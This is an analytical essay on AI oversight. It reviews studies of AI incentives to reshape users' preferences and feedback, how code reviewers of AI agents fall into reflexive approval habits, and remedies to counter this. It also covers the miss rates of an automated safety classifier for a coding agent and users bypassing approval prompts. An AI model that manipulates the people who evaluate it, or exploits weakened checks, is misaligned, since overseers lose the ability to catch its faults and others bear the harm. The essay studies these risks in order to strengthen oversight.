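Training can also favor changing the person. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a news recommender that scores points for correctly predicting what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. An incentive to change the audience exists whenever doing so would raise the score. They call the incentive hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, for example because training ignores what happens after the current recommendation.

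The researchers tested how easily a hidden incentive can start to affect a program's behavior. In one simulation, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating reduced its current reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should never have learned to cooperate, and with a standard algorithm it almost never did. They then added an outer process that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of the programs then cooperated, although the rewards hadn't changed. Programs trained with a different algorithm sometimes learned to cooperate even without the outer process.

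Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, so even an ordinary recommender changed its users as a side effect. When they added the outer process, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers interpret the extra change as influence that optimization selected because it improved the score. Since the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how readily real people would change.

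Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out mathematically when such incentives exist. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI. A reviewer's checking routine seems to fit this description. An AI influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. The AI has an incentive to do this if every strategy that maximizes its expected reward influences the person.

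In one of their examples, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, so the AI scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. After three, the AI's total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The researchers prove a general result for a simple case where the person can change only once and cannot change back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the original one, then over a long enough period every best strategy changes the person.

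Training an AI to consider only immediate rewards doesn't remove the problem, because some influence, such as clickbait, earns reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that designers could give an AI whose users may change. Each goal either allowed some undesirable influence or made the AI so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They think standard RLHF is close to one of the riskier goals, in which the person judges everything afterward, in whatever state of mind the AI has left them. The results show that an AI can have an incentive to influence its users, but not how strong that incentive would be for a real coding agent or whether the agent would learn to act on it in training.

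Designers can also change people's feedback on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with people who compared routes for a delivery vehicle in a simple game. Training methods have to assume a rule for how people make such comparisons, such as preferring the route that collects more points or the one with fewer bad decisions. The researchers tried to make people's choices fit whichever rule the training method assumed, without changing what people wanted.

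In an experiment with 124 people, showing each route's score under one of the rules moved people's choices toward that rule, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people a rule, with ten people in each group, also moved their choices toward it. When they moved on to a different game, those who had learned to count points still followed their rule more than untrained people did, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not. Even rewording the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but statistically significant effect. In a later experiment, a new wording meant to favor one rule significantly shifted people toward another.

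Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results show that people's feedback can change even when the goal they are judging by stays the same. The influence came from the researchers, not from an AI, and the study did not examine habits or test whether the effects lasted. The situation also changed the feedback of Treiman's participants, who refused more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI. A routine learned over months of reviewing might well change people's feedback too.

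None of these studies covers the whole loop, in which an AI changes how people check its work and their approvals then train its next version. The coding assistant that adjusts its delay based on developers' reactions is a small, real example of part of this loop, because its timing affects the reactions it learns from.

### Objections

A reviewer who spends all day with one AI agent learns much of her routine from the system whose faults she has to find. Tools and colleagues have always shaped inspectors, and nothing in the covariance formula is specific to AI, but inspectors usually learn from many sources. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) review more than 400 papers and argue that people's adaptation to AI deserves study alongside AI's adaptation to people. They quote earlier researchers who held that using technology changes how people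 think.

The same agent may also shape thousands of reviewers in the same way, which would make second opinions less useful. In breast screening, having a second person read the X-rays could increase the number of cancers found by 4 to 15 percent, according to *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*. In the example, the reviewer who skimmed the settings missed 74 faults. If a colleague with the same routine checks her work, about 65 still get through, compared with about 9 if the colleague reads the settings closely.

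Another objection is that people adapt to steering that puts them at a disadvantage, as the drivers did with the car that kept cutting in. But the drivers could see the disadvantage at once, while a reviewer may never hear about a fault she missed. The objection is stronger where people get results quickly, as Dissanayake's participants did.

A learned routine can also improve checking. Someone who has reviewed an agent for a year may know where it goes wrong and look there first, like the reviewer in the last row of the table. In Shi's study, help from an AI also raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warn that computer aids can affect decisions in complex ways that common assessment methods may miss. So an AI can make the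 covariance either positive or negative. The argument shows that a routine shaped by the AI can be a weaker check, but not that it usually will be.

Finally, influence may not be a defect if the person would endorse it on reflection. Krueger and colleagues don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. But it is hard to decide whose endorsement counts, since Bob the believer would approve of what the AI did to him. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict standard, under which the person must be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing, judged from every state of mind they could end up in.

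A more practical test of oversight is to count the faults that get through. A developer might sincerely endorse a routine that saves her two hours a day, both before and after she acquires it. But if the routine also lets more faults through, much of the harm falls on the people who use her software, and her endorsement doesn't settle whether the check is good enough for them.

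## What keeps these habits useful and easy to change?

A developer might want to keep a routine that saves her two hours a day but stop it from letting extra faults through. She could have the AI help less often, make herself think before accepting its work, change the cue that starts the habit, or automate the check. Each option has a drawback, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

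### Choosing when to help

People tend to stop listening to an assistant that gives advice they don't need. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) modeled an assistant that sometimes withholds advice so that people will still follow it when it matters. In the model, a person makes a series of decisions in situations that are either familiar or unfamiliar. The assistant observes the kind of situation and whether the person decided correctly. It cannot observe the person's engagement, θ, the probability that they will follow advice when they get it. At each step it chooses whether to advise or stay silent, aiming to maximize the number of correct decisions over time, with later ones counting slightly less.

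Engagement changes with experience. Unneeded advice lowers it:

θ → θ(1 − η)

Advice that prevents a mistake raises it, and so does any mistake the person makes alone or while ignoring advice:

θ → θ + η(1 − θ)

Steyvers and Mayer assume that each piece of unneeded advice reduces a person's engagement by 30 percent (η = 0.3). A fully engaged person who gets five such pieces then has a 17 percent chance of following the sixth, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. After 20 pieces, the chance is below 0.1 percent. If the situation then becomes unfamiliar, the person ignores the advice until a few mistakes restore their engagement. The AI's best strategy is therefore to stay silent in familiar situations.

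In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, simulated people were right 91 percent of the time with this strategy, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with no advice. In the paper's wider set of simulations, the figures were 86.6, 83.6 and 65.1 percent, so good timing improved on constant advice by about three percentage points rather than six. When people made more mistakes in familiar situations, constant advice was the best strategy.

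No real people took part in the study. In the model, the advice is always right, so the ideal user follows all of it, but an overseer has to be ready to reject some advice. The strategy also lets people practice on their own only in situations they already handle well.

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) aimed for something closer to independent skill. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides when a student may use a chatbot. The program tracked the student's failed attempts, time on the task and earlier AI use. The researchers rewarded it for giving access after a struggle and penalized it for giving access too soon. They trained it on simulated students, then tested it with 105 real ones, who read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. After a drawing task to distract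 them, the students all took a test without AI and judged which of their answers were right.

| Access to the chatbot | Students | Average requests | Test score, out of 8 | Answers judged correctly, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 36 | 11.25 | 4.03 | 5.17 |
| Timed by the program | 37 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 5.95 |
| Never | 32 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.84 |

In the timed group, 43.2 percent of students never used the chatbot, either because the program never opened it or because they chose not to. The group scored significantly higher than students with unlimited access, but no higher than students with no access. The benefit may therefore have come from using AI less, whatever the timing. Testing this would require another group with the same amount of access at random moments.

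Rotter and colleagues also suggest that timed access may be better than no access, because students in the timed group made fewer mistakes during the reading tasks. That difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for gender. Everyone in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so one unusual session could have affected the results.

One student described being tempted to give wrong answers on purpose, because a few wrong answers unlocked the chatbot. With daily use, answering wrongly on purpose could itself become a habit.

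### Making people think before they accept

Another approach keeps the AI's help but makes people reason about it before they can continue, a step designers call a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these on 214 people, who each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

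One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just pressed a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if prompt accepted it most often. This was the only statistically significant difference in how often people accepted faulty work. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions prompt the most effective, but they showed only that it did better than the what-if prompt, not that it did better than a button.

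The assumptions group was the most accurate in the unadjusted results, but in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of an accurate judgment were less than half the button group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks people found easier. Both reversals would make sense if that analysis had counted wrong judgments instead of right ones, in which case the assumptions prompt did beat the button. The paper doesn't address this, so the evidence for the prompt remains uncertain.

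Participants rated the combined prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone. But the combination did not make them significantly more accurate than other participants, and they found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining prompts "may be ineffective or even detrimental." The results better support "ineffective", since the only clear harm was the extra effort. A company that chose its prompts by user ratings would probably have picked the combination.

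A forcing prompt is also a cue, since it appears in the same place every time. The participants saw it five times in an hour, too few to learn to click through it. After a few months, a developer might choose the first assumption on the list as automatically as she used to press accept. Designers could save such prompts for large or unusual plans, but the experiment did not test whether rarer prompts work better.

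### Changing the cue

Habits depend on cues, so a team could also change what reviewers see, how often they see it, or what happens afterward. Yu and colleagues proposed three such measures for code review but did not test them. The table lists those three first, then two others.

| Remedy | How it could help | Evidence so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating reviewers | Nobody reviews the same agent often enough to form a strong habit | Only proposed | New reviewers know less about the agent and the code |
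| Flagging long runs of approvals | A second person checks work that someone may have approved on reflex | Only proposed | Careful reviewers of good agents get flagged too |
| Showing reviewers their approval trend and later defects | Reviewers find out what they missed | Only proposed, but feedback helped in a related experiment | Someone has to trace each defect to a review |
| Planting test items | Approving becomes less predictable, and missed faults become visible | Used to measure checking, but not tested as a remedy in the studies described here | Reviewers spend time on fake faults |
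| Asking about plans instead of single steps | Reviewers get fewer and more varied questions | Users reject plans far more often than steps, but not necessarily because they check them better | A harmful step may not appear in the plan |

Rotating reviewers probably doesn't erase their habits, so a reviewer who comes back to an agent after a month away may resume her old routine. Rotation may help more by bringing in someone who skims different parts of the work. That benefit disappears if everyone on the team learned to review from the same agent.

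Flagging long runs of approvals is a poor way to distinguish a careless reviewer from a careful reviewer of good work. If a reviewer approves a share p of the work and each decision is independent, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is p²⁰. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer approved 93.5 percent of an improved agent's work, which gives a 26 percent chance. A reviewer whose checking had weakened approved 95.2 percent, which gives 37 percent. The flag could still help a team decide which work to check twice, but treating it as evidence against anyone would be unfair. Reviewers could also avoid the flag by occasionally sending back a good change.

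Feedback seems more likely to help. Programmers in Dissanayake's study caught more hidden faults after seeing their earlier results, though practice may partly explain the improvement. A record of defects found after review would give reviewers similar information, but weeks later.

Planted items could provide that feedback immediately. Bouton's experiments may offer little support for using them to prevent habits, though. Rats that could earn a pellet during only half the tones did not form a habit, whereas no team would plant faults in half of an agent's work. If planting raised the share of bad items from 1 to 3 percent, the average prediction error from the earlier formula, 2p(1 − p), would rise from 0.02 to 0.06, still far below its maximum of 0.5. When the signal was a lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits at either rate of reward, and an approval prompt that appears on a screen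 may be more like the lever than the tone.

The rats also found out immediately whether a pellet was coming. A reviewer who approves a planted fault and hears nothing learns only that approving is safe. The animal findings are therefore a reason to try planting faults, but only weak evidence that it would work. Teams that do so should tell reviewers right away which faults they missed. The faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, or reviewers may learn to look in the wrong places.

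Asking people to approve plans would spare them a series of nearly identical prompts, but people miss errors in plans too. In Ghosh's experiment, participants judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones. The researchers also made sure that every draft followed its plan, whereas a real agent might depart from a plan after the user approves it.

### Removing the human step

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an automated check, the default for new sessions of its coding agent on most individual and team plans. At first, large companies and people using the agent through other services had to turn it on. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

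Auto mode sends each action to a program that tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the ordinary approval prompts come back.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the program let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding the human check to the program would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

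Testers refused nearly 15 percent of the commands that the program blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5 percent) that it missed. If people and the program had missed commands independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the pattern suggests that people and the program tended to miss the same commands, which makes a second check less useful. A developer guarding her own files might catch more than the testers did.

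Auto mode added a check for many users who had been skipping the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed these prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

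People still have to decide what the agent should do, judge its plans, respond to requests about blocked actions, and review the finished work. At Adobe, for example, agents run in auto mode and engineers receive finished pull requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. These tasks take more judgment than answering a prompt about running tests. But habit is still a problem, since Yu's reviewers also became more approving of finished pull requests.

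Losing the skill of checking single commands matters only if someone will need it again. In auto mode, approval prompts return after repeated blocks, when the agent is likely to be doing something unusual. The person who sees them may not have judged a command for weeks or followed what the agent was doing. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of loss, but the colonoscopy studies found no clear lasting loss, and most of Anthropic's testers showed little checking to begin with.

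The break from daily prompts could also help, because people no longer practice accepting safe ones all day. But when the prompts return, they may look just like the old ones and revive the old response. A company could find out which happens by asking people to judge a few recorded commands every month, then showing them the answers. This would take a few minutes and keep some of the skill in use.

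### Building a good habit on purpose

People can use the same process to make themselves check more. In *HabitWalk*, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) tried to build a walking habit in adults in Switzerland who wanted to be more active. Each person chose a once-daily cue, such as finishing lunch, and planned to take a brisk 15-minute walk after it. Every day for 105 days, a phone app randomized whether they got a reminder shortly before the cue and, separately, whether they were asked that morning to write a sentence committing to the walk. An activity tracker recorded the walks, and each evening people rated from 1 to 5 how automatic it felt to walk after the cue.

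Repetition helped, with people scoring 0.16 points higher on automaticity on days when they recorded a walk. Reminders alone had no detectable effect on automaticity or, in the main analysis, on whether people walked.

Baretta and colleagues' estimates give little support to their tentative suggestion that reminders work when people also do the commitment task. A reminder alone changed the score by −0.05, the task alone by −0.03, and combining them added 0.06. These sum to −0.02, so a day with both scored about the same as a day with neither. The extra effect of combining them was also no longer significant in some of the other analyses.

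By the end, only seven of 24 people had fitted scores above the middle of the scale. Forty people started, but the researchers left out 16 who missed too many ratings, so the result for all 40 may be worse.

A reminder can tell people when to act, but for a habit to last, they have to repeat the action in response to a cue that will be there later. Someone who walks only when the phone buzzes may be learning to respond to the buzz. A reviewer who wants to check an agent's settings should therefore tie the check to something that happens with any tool, such as opening a proposed change. With the plan "When I open a change, I go to the settings first," going to the settings becomes automatic while the reviewer still reads them deliberately.

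This routine is also fairly easy to change. If a new agent makes most of its mistakes elsewhere, the reviewer can keep the cue and choose a different place to start. The first weeks with a new tool are probably a good time to do this.

### Who should choose the habits?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, including what kinds of reliance they may encourage. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, though the document describes how much latitude to give users as a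 difficult question.

Askell and colleagues also give high priority to not undermining human oversight, by which they mean not actively undermining the people who act as a check on AI. That rule doesn't seem to cover a reviewer who stops reading because the agent is usually right. The guidance on reliance fits her case better, but it concerns what is good for the person who relies on the AI, and the faults she misses may mostly harm others.

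On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names human agency as one of five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that the update adds default behaviors to support it.

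Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) considers the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. Reliance on AI produces many such cases. For example, an assistant that does whatever a person asks respects their choices, but may leave them less able to act without it later. Both companies' documents also describe how their models are meant to behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as described.

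The main argument for letting users choose is that they know which abilities they want to keep. A shop owner who needs a website may not want to become a programmer, and compulsory practice would waste her time. People also bypass safeguards that annoy them, as many users did with approval prompts. And a company that decides which habits are good for people gains a lot of influence over them while also profiting from their use of its product.

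The argument for protective defaults is that they can protect people who would not think to ask for protection. People often don't choose their habits. Habits form through repetition whatever the settings are, so leaving the settings alone also shapes them. People are also poor judges of how well they check, and Ghosh's participants gave their highest ratings to a combination of prompts that did not make them more accurate.

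Letting users choose makes most sense when they bear most of the consequences, as the shop owner does. When other people depend on the check, they have a stronger claim to help decide how it works, and the number of faults it misses should matter more than how the routine feels to the reviewer. Someone outside the company that makes the AI should also count those faults.

A protective default can still leave users a choice. In auto mode, users can switch to another mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can lock the setting for a whole organization. The automated check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which she is less likely to do by reflex.
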